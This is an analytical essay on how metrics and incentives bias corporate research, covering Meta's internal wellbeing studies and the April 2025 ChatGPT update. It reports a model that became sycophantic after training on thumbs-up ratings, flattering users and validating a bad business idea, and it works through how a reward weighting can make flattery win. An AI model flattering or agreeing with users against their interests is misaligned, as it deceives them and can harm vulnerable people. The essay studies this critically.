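The same process can operate inside a company, with promotions in place of grants. Suppose a company has ten product teams. Five judge a new feature by how much people use it in the first two weeks, and five by whether users are still glad to have it three months later. The first five teams have six successful launches a year each. The others have two each, because their tests take longer and more of their ideas fail.

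Suppose the company appoints new team leaders in proportion to past successes, and the leaders keep the methods they learned. The usage teams have 30 of the 40 successes, so they supply 75% of the next leaders. They supply 90% in the following round and 96% in the one after. The company never ordered anyone to stop asking whether users were glad, and it may sincerely believe that it promotes on merit.

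In some ways a company is more vulnerable than a scientific field. Lown's group could look for money elsewhere, but a product team has one employer, which chooses both the measure of success and the people who succeed. The quick measure has the same advantage as in cardiology, since a team can count clicks within days but may need a year to learn about users' regret. Holman and Bruner's result about the second funder also applies. A company that gives a budget for user wellbeing to its most successful teams may be giving it to the people least likely to find a problem.

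Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that new studies tend to borrow their designs from older ones, so a biased design that a technology company publishes may also spread to research the company has no part in.

On this account, the sincerity of a company's researchers is poor evidence that their conclusions are sound. The usage teams are honest. Their measure may also be a good one for most features, in which case the selection does little harm. That depends on how often higher usage goes with lasting approval, and a company where 96% of team leaders measure only usage would struggle to find out.

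### What makes such research wrong, and not just partial

If everyone involved is sincere and breaks no rules, a company could reply that its research reflects its priorities, as all research does. That reply has a serious philosophical argument behind it. A stricter safety test for a chemical misses fewer real dangers but raises more false alarms. Evidence alone can't settle how to balance the two risks, because that depends on how bad each mistake would be. A plastics maker might say that it worries more about false alarms than its critics do. They could then object on moral grounds but not scientific ones.

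The philosopher Torsten Wilholt (2009), in *Bias and values in scientific research*, accepts that interests and values can't be separated cleanly from science, but argues that some research is still deficient as research because of someone's preference for a particular result. Ohnesorge (2020), in *The Limits of Conventional Justification*, sets out the reasoning. Scientists can't check everything themselves, so they have to rely on one another's results. To do that, they need to know roughly what risks of error their colleagues have accepted, and they know this from shared conventions about method. Exactly how much risk a convention allows matters less than whether everybody follows it. On this view, bias is breaking such a convention to make a preferred result more likely. It is wrong because it lets others rely on a result as if it had met the common standard.

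One of Wilholt's examples is bisphenol A, a chemical in food and drink cans that acts like the hormone oestrogen. Reutlinger (2020), in *What is epistemically wrong with research affected by sponsorship bias*, describes a 2005 survey in which 90% of publicly funded studies found significant effects from low doses, and none of the industry-funded studies did. Some of the industry studies had used a strain of rat that barely responds to oestrogen-like substances. Two of them had included a known oestrogen-like carcinogen as a check, because it should have produced an effect if the test was working. It produced none, and the published articles didn't mention that it had served as a check. Later industry studies left the check out.

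The choice of rat, the best-known example of a rigged design, doesn't fully explain why the industry results were different. Among the surveyed studies that did not use the strain, 94 of the 98 government-funded ones reported effects, and none of the 8 industry-funded ones did.

Wilholt's account fits the rat studies, where industry fell below toxicologists' existing standard, but it fits industrial selection poorly. Morganroth's method was a legitimate option when the companies chose to fund it, and it later became the convention, so nobody broke a convention. Ohnesorge makes a similar objection about drug trials. Companies leave an estimated 95% of first-phase results unpublished, which makes it harder to detect the harms of similar drugs later. This is accepted practice, so by Wilholt's definition the companies aren't biased. Ohnesorge would treat conventions as provisional, and criticise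 them whenever a different one would let researchers detect more harms without missing more benefits.

Reutlinger instead locates the fault in false claims about how strongly the data support a conclusion. One example is a year-long trial of the arthritis drug Celebrex. The published article reported fewer side effects than with older drugs, but it used only the first six months of data, and the advantage disappeared over the full year. Applying this account requires neither a convention nor proof of what the researchers intended, but somebody still has to judge what the data support, which is often the point in dispute.

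The difference between these accounts matters for technology companies. They routinely test features by their effect on usage, so on Wilholt's view a company that does this breaks no convention and is not at fault. On Reutlinger's view, it depends on what the company concludes. The data may support the conclusion that people sent more messages, but it is a stronger claim that people prefer this version. If the test couldn't register annoyance or regret, it resembles a cancer study in rats that can't respond to the chemical. A company could check its measure as the toxicologists did, by trying it on a feature that users are known to regret and seeing whether it detects a problem.

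Wilholt's concern with trust explains why the problem is worse when other people depend on the result. A company that misjudges what users want from a button, and uses the finding only internally, has made a business error. If it presents the same finding to regulators or users, or trains an assistant on it, it is asking other people to rely on research they can't check.

### When a company pays for misreading its users

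One objection to the comparison with drug companies is that a technology company studies its users largely for its own guidance, whereas a drug maker gains when doctors overestimate its product and so has a motive to mislead them. A technology company that fools itself about its users builds things they don't want and loses them to a competitor. Even Bak-Coleman and colleagues, who criticize the industry, describe learning from user data as part of a technology company's daily operations and essential to its profits. On this argument, internal research should be among the most accurate there is, because the people paying for it need the truth.

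The objection is largely right for predictions about what people will click, buy or renew. The company can see from its accounts within days or months whether it was correct, and a team that keeps overestimating sales will not last long. Sometimes the company also learns quickly that users are unhappy. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days after complaints that the model had started flattering users. Tobacco companies even used the truth about smokers' regret commercially.

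Whether users would endorse a feature on reflection affects a company's revenue only if it changes what they do. Suppose an app earns $10 a month from each user, and a new feature raises this to $10.50. A year later, 30% of users wish they had never had the feature, but only a tenth of those people leave. The company now earns 97% of $10.50, or about $10.19, for each original user, which is still more than before. The feature would reduce revenue only if more than about 4.8% of all users left, or roughly one in six of those who regret it.

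A company with perfect knowledge of its revenue would therefore keep the feature. It deceives itself only if it also concludes that users want the feature, and that mistake does it no harm. The mistake may even be useful, since employees would rather believe they are helping people, and spokespeople are more convincing when they are sincere.

The market corrects such a mistake sooner in businesses where users can easily leave without losing touch with friends or access to files, notice the problem themselves before harm has built up for years, and trace it to a particular feature rather than blame their own lack of willpower. A monthly subscription that is easy to cancel gives a company somewhat better information than advertising does, though people also renew out of habit. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, the correction comes only when a user quits, which is too late to keep that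 user.

The objection also assumes that a company is like a single person who suffers the consequences of being wrong. The manager who launches the feature may have been promoted and moved to another job by the time users leave. In the lawsuit experiment, the people who misjudged the case bore the penalty themselves within the hour, and they were still biased. It would be surprising if weaker and later penalties were better at preventing bias.

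A company's income is even less likely to correct its mistakes about what benefits users, because people often can't tell whether a product has done them good. A developer that looked only at demand for the warmer AI models in Kirk and colleagues' experiment would have had good reason to think it was succeeding. To learn that users' psychosocial health had not discernibly improved, the developer would have had to pay to measure it and risk a result it didn't want.

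A technology company's success is decent evidence that it can predict what its users will do. But when its assistant overrides a request, the company also has to be right about what the user would endorse or benefit from, and mistakes about that can go uncorrected for years when they favour the company.

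## Meta's internal research on its users' wellbeing

Meta, called Facebook until 2021, owns Facebook and Instagram and earns nearly all its money by selling its users' attention to advertisers. It also employs researchers to study those users. Employees have leaked some of this research and lawsuits have made more of it public, so outsiders can examine several cases in which the company had evidence that people's use of a product was at odds with their interests. As with the tobacco files, journalists and plaintiffs chose which documents to quote, and Meta calls the plaintiffs' selection misleading.

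### The feed change of 2018

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, changed the goal of Facebook's product teams from focusing on relevant content to helping people have "more meaningful social interactions" (Fortune, 2018). The change affected the News Feed, the ranked stream of posts where people spend most of their time on Facebook. Zuckerberg said that interacting with friends and family was better for wellbeing than passively watching videos, and he expected the time people spent on Facebook to fall. According to Nieman Lab, he soon announced that changes to the site had reduced that time by roughly 50 million hours a day.

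Facebook may have had commercial motives for giving up 50 million hours of use a day. Zuckerberg also said that time spent interacting with people was more profitable than passive viewing (WGBH, 2018). *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes another motive, based on internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook altogether. In a training video, an employee cited the company's "ethical duty" to users and added that "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them".

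So the company may well have believed that the change would be good for both users and business. The problem was how it measured success. Facebook couldn't observe whether an interaction was meaningful, so it counted actions. A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned 5, and a significant comment earned 30, with multipliers that depended on how the people involved knew each other. Without the multipliers, a family photo with 200 likes and 5 significant comments would score 350, while a post that started a quarrel, with 20 likes and 40 significant comments, would score 1,220.

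Publishers and politicians adapted to the change. Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, told Facebook that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". The social media team of one Polish party estimated that the change had shifted its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative. Both had reasons to blame Facebook, since BuzzFeed had lost traffic and a party would rather not take responsibility for its own attacks. Facebook's own researchers had less reason to exaggerate, and they found misinformation, toxicity and violent content "inordinately prevalent among reshares".

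The evidence from ordinary users was mixed. Users found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. In tests in August 2018, the change slowed the decline in comments and mostly increased the number of people who used Facebook each day. But when data scientists repeatedly surveyed users that summer, within months of the launch, many felt that their feeds had got worse.

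In 2020 a team led by Anna Stepanov proposed removing a boost for posts likely to be reshared in long chains. Facebook had already removed it for civic and health posts, after early tests reduced the spread of false content. Stepanov wrote that Zuckerberg was open to testing a wider change, but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". MSI was the score for meaningful social interactions, which Facebook had introduced two years earlier, citing users' wellbeing. Facebook was now prepared to refuse a change intended to reduce harm if it materially lowered that score.

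In 2021, three years after the surveys in which users complained about their feeds, Facebook expanded tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. The tests were part of a broader effort prompted by user surveys. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the downsides of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits.

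### Posts that users called "bad for the world"

Facebook also asked users whether particular posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) reports that the posts with the widest reach were more likely to be rated bad. A team then trained an algorithm to predict which posts users would rate as bad, and moved those posts down the feed.

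In early tests people saw less objectionable content, but they also opened Facebook less often. "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions," the team wrote in an internal summary. The team then tried a version that covered more posts but demoted each of them less strongly. Facebook approved this version, which left more of the objectionable content in the feed and had no effect on visits or time spent.

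A Facebook spokesman, Joe Osborne, told Roose and colleagues that no change to the feed "is ever solely made because of its impact on time spent". That may be true, but the team, in its own summary, gave the drop in visits as its reason for abandoning the stronger version.

A better defence is that people may want to see posts they consider "bad for the world", since plenty of people enjoy gossip that they think the world could do without. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, a user's reflective side decides whether to visit, so fewer visits would mean that people were getting less of what they really wanted. But people often open an app out of habit, and a calmer feed may have weakened that habit. We can't tell from the number of visits which explanation is right. Facebook could have asked people in each group how happy they were with their feed, but Roose and colleagues don't mention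 such a survey.

Whatever the drop in visits meant, the team ended up looking for a version that avoided it. A company that always does this will adopt only the improvements that don't reduce visits, and it will never learn whether users would have appreciated the others.

The conflict may be smaller than Facebook's first test suggests. Northwestern University (2026) describes an experiment that compared an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed and a feed that demoted toxic posts and the most prolific posters. The researchers analysed about 20 million posts over two months and surveyed participants weekly. The redesigned feed reduced people's exposure to toxic content without making the platform less enjoyable. However, a company could get this result and still lose traffic, because people could enjoy the platform just as much but visit it less often.

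### Project Mercury

Most of what outsiders know about Project Mercury comes from one side of a lawsuit. *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025) is a brief by lawyers for American school districts, which are suing Meta and other social media companies. The lawyers wrote it to persuade a judge to let the case go to trial, and the Meta documents they cited were not public when they filed it.

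Meta began the project in 2019 to study how its apps affected polarisation, news consumption, wellbeing and daily social life, according to Legal Reader's *Lawsuit* (2025). In 2020 it worked with the survey firm Nielsen on a test in which people stopped using Facebook for a week. They reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. According to the plaintiffs' account in Carrier Management, Meta then called off further work, did not publish the findings, and told its staff that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the results.

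The plaintiffs quote a staff researcher who disagreed and wrote that "The Nielsen study does show causal impact on social comparison". Another employee asked what would happen "If the results are bad and we don't publish and they leak", and whether Meta would then look like the tobacco companies that kept quiet about cigarettes. Some news reports presented this question as a complaint about findings Meta already had, but the "if" suggests that the employee may have written it before seeing any. Reports differ on other details too. Reuters' *Meta shut down internal research into mental health effects of Facebook, Instagram* (2025) said that the study included Instagram and that staff had vouched for the result to Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global public policy. The later version in Carrier Management includes neither claim.

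Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, accepts that participants in the Mercury project felt better and that Meta stopped it, but Meta and the plaintiffs disagree about what the result meant and why the project ended. The plaintiffs also accuse Meta of lying to Congress when it said it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. The Mercury result alone can't prove this accusation, because the finding the plaintiffs quote is about people who left Facebook, not teenage girls in particular.

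Neither Carrier Management nor Legal Reader gives the number of participants, the size of the improvement, or whether Meta randomly chose who would take the break. Without random assignment, the researcher's phrase "causal impact" would be too strong.

### Meta's reply

Stone says that Mercury was planned in stages and that this study was the pilot, meant to find a design that overcame "expectation effects", which occur when people feel better because they expect to. According to Stone, Meta stopped because the pilot failed to do this. Fast Company reports that Stone also said the company was disappointed by this failure, not by the findings themselves. In Stone's view, the study found only that a break helped people who already thought Facebook harmed them, which "doesn't show anything about the actual effect of using the platform".

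Participants' expectations could have biased Mercury's results, because people knew they had left Facebook and the study relied on their own reports of how they felt. A drug trial can address this problem by giving some patients a placebo, but a study of leaving Facebook has no equivalent. Abandoning a study when its pilot fails is also normal practice.

But Stone's conclusion goes too far. Suppose half the participants expected to feel better and improved by 2 points on some scale, while the other half expected no change and didn't improve. Expectation may have produced the whole gain, or the first group may have correctly noticed that Facebook was making them unhappy. To separate the two explanations, researchers could vary the expectations, for instance by telling a random half of the participants that breaks usually help and the rest that they usually don't.

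Expectation effects are also a weak reason not to publish the result. Stone describes the result as confirming public research that "demonstrates the same effect". In one such study, Allcott et al. (2019) had already found that people who left Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections felt better. Those participants also knew that they had left Facebook, and the researchers still published their findings. Meta could have published its result too and explained this weakness.

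Meta's case would be stronger if it judged favorable findings as strictly as unfavorable ones. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point to a Meta study of benefits to wellbeing that used a statistical significance threshold of 0.1 instead of the usual, stricter 0.05. They also cite recent industry research that attributes some of social media's harm to users' negative mindsets about it, an argument close to Stone's about Mercury.

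The strongest evidence for Meta would be a plan, written before the results came in, stating how the pilot would be judged. The decision to stop would look reasonable if that plan defined failure as Stone does, but it would look like motivated reasoning, or worse, if staff raised the problem only after seeing that people felt better.

In written answers to the US Senate, Sattizahn (2025), a former Meta researcher, said that company lawyers reviewed research on subjects such as child harm at every stage, and ruled out entire studies because it would be "risky" for Meta to have the knowledge. This is one former employee's account and doesn't concern Mercury. If it is accurate, Meta sometimes blocked research before it began, as the Tobacco Institute had when it declined to study how children saw smoking.

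### What courts and juries decided in 2026

In June 2026, the federal court handling the school districts' lawsuit ruled in a related case, in which 29 states accuse Meta of deceiving the public about harm to young users. Meta had asked the court to decide the case without a trial, and the court refused (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2026). A judge considering such a request has to view the evidence in the light most favourable to the other side. The court therefore found that a jury could reasonably believe the states, without deciding whether their accusations are true.

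Meta had argued that its claims that its products aren't addictive could not be false, because the standard diagnostic manuals don't list social media addiction. The judge replied that an ordinary person might take those claims to mean that Meta didn't design its products to make teenagers use them compulsively. Internal documents gave the states some support, including a 2019 presentation on teenagers' wellbeing in which Meta staff wrote that "addiction is common on IG" (Instagram). Zuckerberg's testimony is firmer evidence than the staff's wording. He answered yes when asked whether Meta knew that "problematic use" was a real issue for a meaningful portion of its users.

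A 2023 presentation reported that 56% of teenagers on Instagram in Meta's survey found it hard to manage their time on social media. Those who said that it interfered with their lives were 2.1 times as likely to delete Instagram, so the presentation listed problematic use as a cause of lost customers. Meta therefore had a market incentive to reduce problematic use, but the strength of that incentive depends on how many teenagers left, which can't be determined from the ratio.

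In September 2026 a jury in Santa Fe found that Meta had wilfully deceived the public in 26 of 29 statements (Hendrix, *Eight Years On, Cambridge Analytica Scandal Catches Up With Meta*, 2026). The statements were about the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal and Facebook's policies on hate speech, violence and misinformation. The penalty was $25 billion (Global News, *Meta ordered to pay US$25B after jury says it misled consumers*, 2026). The verdict damages Meta's credibility, but it isn't a finding about Mercury or any other research on wellbeing.

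### The same question under a public plan

In the same year as the Mercury test, Meta took part in a public experiment on much the same question. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users studied in the weeks before the 2020 US presidential election. Meta covered the research costs, according to *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, but it could not block publication, and academics it did not pay had the final say over the analysis.

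The researchers randomly chose 27% of the participants and offered them $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks. They offered everyone else $25 to stay off for the first week only. After the election, participants reported how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

People who left Facebook for six weeks scored 0.060 standard deviations better on an index of the three answers. That improvement would move a typical user from the 50th percentile of emotional state to about the 52nd, and is 22% of the average effect of psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy. Leaving Instagram produced an improvement of 0.041, which was not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes tested. The Instagram improvement was 0.111 among women aged 18 to 24, but the public plan did not include that comparison.

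Because the comparison group also took a week off, everyone knew they were in a study about leaving social media. This partly solves the problem Stone described, though people who stayed away longer may still have expected to benefit more. The shared week off also means the experiment measured the effect of five extra weeks away, whereas Mercury measured the effect of one week.

The true effect could be larger or smaller than these estimates. Participants who quit Facebook put about three quarters of the freed time into other apps, and those who quit Instagram put in all of it. The experiment therefore mostly compares Meta's products with apps such as TikTok and YouTube, not with life offline. Bak-Coleman and colleagues add that harm built up over years may not reverse in a few weeks, and that a person who quits still lives among people who haven't, like a non-smoker in an office full of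 smokers. The estimates could also be too large, because fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited took part, and all of them were willing to leave for $25 a week. Those who get the most out of Facebook probably declined.

Mercury and the public experiment both found that people feel better without Facebook. If the public estimate is roughly right, the effect Meta kept quiet about was modest on average and far smaller than the harm from cigarettes. Meta paid for the public experiment, and the unfavourable result was still published. This suggests that who controls publication can matter more than who pays, although one pair of studies can't prove it. Even with a public plan, the paper did not come out until April 2025, more than four years after the experiment ended.

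In Allcott's earlier experiment, people valued Facebook less after four weeks away than they had before, and they used it much less once they were free to return. Their earlier use was partly due to not having tried living without it. Use is therefore an imperfect measure of preference, and a company that observes only its active users won't detect the problem.

### Asking Twitter's users about their feeds

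Experiments in which people leave a platform can't show whether the feed suits those who stay. Milli, Carroll and colleagues investigated this on Twitter, now X, in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), with funding from a university research centre. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users and collected, through each user's browser, the top ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown them and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The users then saw these tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see similar ones.

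Twitter's own A/B tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement-based feed, but when asked, users only slightly preferred the tweets it selected, by 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, the preference went the other way, by 0.18 standard deviations. The political tweets that the algorithm picked were much angrier and left readers feeling worse about the other side. Milli and colleagues had registered their main analyses in advance, including the one on which tweets users valued.

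The algorithm therefore worked against its users mainly on politics, where Facebook also decided in 2021 that engagement was a poor guide. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users as a whole, and the study covered only a single moment, so the exact figures may not hold for other users or at other times.

Milli and colleagues also simulated a remedy, a feed made up of the ten tweets each user had rated highest. These feeds were less angry and less partisan. But nearly all the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. With only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, the simulation can't show what a full feed would look like, but it suggests that a company could replace clicks with ratings and still give people a feed that favors their own side.

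## The April 2025 ChatGPT update: approval read as benefit

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, partly because of favorable user ratings, but withdrew it within days. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered and agreed with people at the expense of accuracy or their own good.

Two accounts describe the decision from the inside. OpenAI published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) on 2 May, a week after the launch. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation from November, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

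OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had decided the model was behaving badly, and that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

### How a thumbs-up became part of the training

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model answers a prompt, and OpenAI scores the answer on several reward signals, then adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

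That was a sensible idea, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people also give a thumbs-up to answers that tell them they are right. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

A simple case shows how that can happen. OpenAI's account gives no weights, so these numbers are invented. Suppose the total reward is

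reward = (1 − *w*) × primary score + *w* × thumbs score

Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on thumbs ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If thumbs ratings have a weight *w* of 0.2 and the primary signal has the rest, the candid answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If *w* is 0.4, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68, and training pushes the model towards flattery. The flattering answer scores higher once *w* passes one third. If *w* started at zero, two changes that each raised it by 0.2 would look harmless when tested separately, but together they would reward flattery.

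OpenAI's early assessment was similar. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and more recent data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the teams that investigated afterwards concluded more definitely that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

### What OpenAI knew before the launch

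Engineers had built many candidate versions of the update and kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests with a small number of users. These tests use thumbs ratings, people's choices between two answers shown side by side, and usage patterns. One version, known internally as HH, did best. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then the company considered the rate at which people returned each day or week an important measure of success.

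The model also did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests OpenAI required before a launch measured sycophancy. The company had researchers studying emotional reliance on ChatGPT, but their work wasn't yet part of the launch process. Its rival Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022.

The objection came from experienced staff, whom OpenAI asks to talk to each new version in what it calls a "vibe check". Some of them reported that this one felt slightly off, but accounts differ on how specific they were. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing, and that some testers were more worried about the change in tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal objection. But if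 the team did name the problem, OpenAI's description of the team's warnings as "subjective flags" makes them sound vaguer than they were.

OpenAI had to choose between acting on the testers' unease and acting on the favorable metrics. It said it launched the update "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model".

### From a good rating to a real benefit

Hannah Wong, a spokesperson for OpenAI, told the Times that the company tracks return visits as a sign that people find ChatGPT useful. Spelled out for the April update, the reasoning has three steps:

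1. Users rated the new version higher and returned to it more often.
2. So they preferred it.
3. So it was better for them.

The ratings and return visits were probably genuine, but a small test reveals little about rare harms. Suppose the update would seriously mislead one user in 10,000 and the test included 5,000 people. The test would then have a 61% chance of including none of the users at risk. Even if it included a few, they would barely change the average rating. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people a week used ChatGPT at the time. At the same rate, the update would seriously mislead 50,000 of them.

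The inference that users preferred the new version is weaker. People rate one answer at a time, and a compliment that pleases them once may annoy them by the fiftieth time. OpenAI conceded something close to this in its first statement after the rollback, writing that it "focused too much on short-term feedback". Users also rated the flattering answer without knowing what a franker one would have told them. Someone told that their business plan is brilliant can't give the answer a thumbs-down for omitting a flaw they don't know about. Return visits have the problem that Kleinberg and colleagues describe, because people may come back out of habit or dependence.

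The public reaction is not good evidence of what most users wanted either. The people in the A/B test liked HH, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's "most vocal users" hated it. Neither the people who post complaints nor those who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down are a random sample of users. Perhaps the average user kept liking the update until OpenAI withdrew it.

That would still not show whether users benefited. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Someone who asked in earnest might have been delighted with that answer and lost their savings a year later, and OpenAI would have recorded only their initial reaction. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. HH was available for about four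 days, so it can't account for most of these cases, and without a comparison group nobody can say how many would have happened anyway. But a person with a delusional belief has good reason to rate a chatbot highly if it agrees with them.

A drug company that tested an antidepressant this way would ask patients after each pill whether they liked it and count how many came back for more. Regulators expect a trial to measure symptoms and side effects, whether or not patients like the drug. OpenAI admits that its A/B tests lacked the right signals to show sycophancy in enough detail, so in effect they measured approval but not this harm.

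Neither account gives the length of the test. The length matters because Kirk and colleagues found that enthusiasm for a warmer AI can fade within weeks.

The test probably compared the update with GG, the version then in use, which OpenAI had released in late March. After the rollback, Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. If the comparison was with GG, the test showed at most that people liked a very flattering model more than a fairly flattering one.

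OpenAI also used the same kind of rating to train the model and to test it. A model trained to earn thumbs-ups will tend to earn them, so a good score was weak evidence of anything else. As with the heart drugs of the 1980s, only a separate measure of how users fared could have shown whether the product helped them.

### An honest mistake, or a decision by the metric

OpenAI's conduct after the launch supports the view that it made an honest mistake. It began the rollback three days after completing the release, although people had returned more often with this version. Within a week it had published an account that included the testers' doubts and called the launch "the wrong call". Meta, by contrast, didn't publish the Mercury result. OpenAI's admissions also deserve extra weight because they went against its own interest.

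How much extra is debatable, because OpenAI could hardly have denied a problem that anyone could show by asking ChatGPT about a silly business idea and posting the reply. A harm that built up over months without users noticing would not have drawn the ridicule that this one did over a weekend.

The correction was also incomplete, because OpenAI went back to a default model that Altman considered too sycophantic. OpenAI described this version, GG, as having "more balanced responses". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company kept GG because it didn't want to lose gains in maths, science and coding. Those gains benefited users, so the company wasn't simply choosing engagement over safety.

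The decision to launch looks worse than the decision to withdraw. When the evidence conflicted, OpenAI followed the measure that rose with the company's success. It asked whether "subjective" doubts were enough to hold back a model that users liked, which put the burden of proof on the testers. It could have put that burden on the user ratings instead, by asking whether a few days of thumbs-ups were enough to overrule the people it employed to notice problems that the metrics didn't capture. Like the advisers who knew about their commission before comparing the investments, the managers knew in advance which answer would count as a success.

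All of this could have happened without anyone thinking about revenue. HH also did better in the ratings and on the standard tests, and OpenAI might have launched it even if daily use had stayed flat. We could learn more from a version that testers loved but that brought fewer people back. Nobody outside the company knows whether OpenAI has ever launched one.

Internal records might settle the point. In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general demanded OpenAI's records on sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). Eight states sued the company in October. The states treat sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI set out to manipulate users and increase engagement, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). These are allegations, and the April update fits them poorly because OpenAI withdrew the version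 that increased engagement. OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading" protections for different ages and will work with experts on more, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

### The users who wanted the warmer model

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which flattered users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the children's media group Common Sense Media found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. Even so, many users were unhappy. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose writer said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Within days, Altman brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers.

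In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that one goal in an accompanying memo was to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Daily use was therefore still a target after the April episode. But Turley was right that some people wanted a warmer model, and a critic who dismissed their wishes as the result of manipulation would be overriding them just as a company might.

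These users missed a model that seemed to care about them, not the April update, which OpenAI had already withdrawn. Warmth doesn't require flattery, since a friend can be kind about a bad business plan and still advise against it. But a single thumbs-up could be a response to either one.

OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, with "only 0.1% of users still choosing GPT‑4o each day". Its reasons were that nearly everyone had moved to GPT-5.2 and that newer models now offered the warmth and creative help people had asked for. The percentage is easy to misread, and commentators disagreed about how many people it represented.

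- Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, applied it to an estimated 100 million daily users and got about 100,000 people.
- AI Newspaper Today's *The #Keep4o Movement* applied it to 800 million weekly users and got about 800,000.

OpenAI's wording fits either calculation. The larger problem is that most of those users could not choose a model. Only paying subscribers could, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026). TBPN Digest's *GPT-4o's companion users may have saved it from retirement* (2025), a summary of a technology talk show, puts the number of subscribers at about 20 million. On that rough figure, 100,000 people would be 0.5% of those who could choose GPT-4o, and 800,000 would be 4%.

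A daily count also leaves out anyone who used the model once or twice a week. The petition *Keep GPT‑4o as a Separate Legacy Model* says ChatGPT routinely sent conversations to GPT-5 even when users had selected GPT-4o. If so, some people may have stopped selecting GPT-4o, and a count based on which model answered would have missed others whose conversations were rerouted.

Even 4% is a small minority, so OpenAI's claim that most usage had moved on still holds after these corrections. But the figure doesn't show that few people wanted GPT-4o, because free users who would have picked it could not, and they are counted as if they had turned it down. OpenAI also had a reason to want a low number, because it preferred to concentrate on its newer models. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* accused the company of teaching people to trust the model and then treating that trust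 as a "psychiatric crisis". That is a campaign's description, but the inconsistency is real. In April 2025 OpenAI had taken users' approval as proof that a model was good, and ten months later it gave little weight to some users' devotion.

### New rules for launches

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to treat problems such as sycophancy, deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the A/B tests look good. This reverses the rule it had followed in April. OpenAI also said it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process, giving more weight to hands-on testing, and announcing even subtle updates along with their known limitations. In some cases volunteers would try a new model before its release. Volunteers are likely to be enthusiasts, so they may miss what would harm a more vulnerable user.

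The promise to block launches is the most important of these. It is also the hardest for outsiders to check, because a model that OpenAI decides not to release leaves no public trace.

OpenAI also said in its first statement that it would "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". That should help detect flattery that users tire of, but not flattery they continue to enjoy, because satisfaction is still a form of approval, even after six months.

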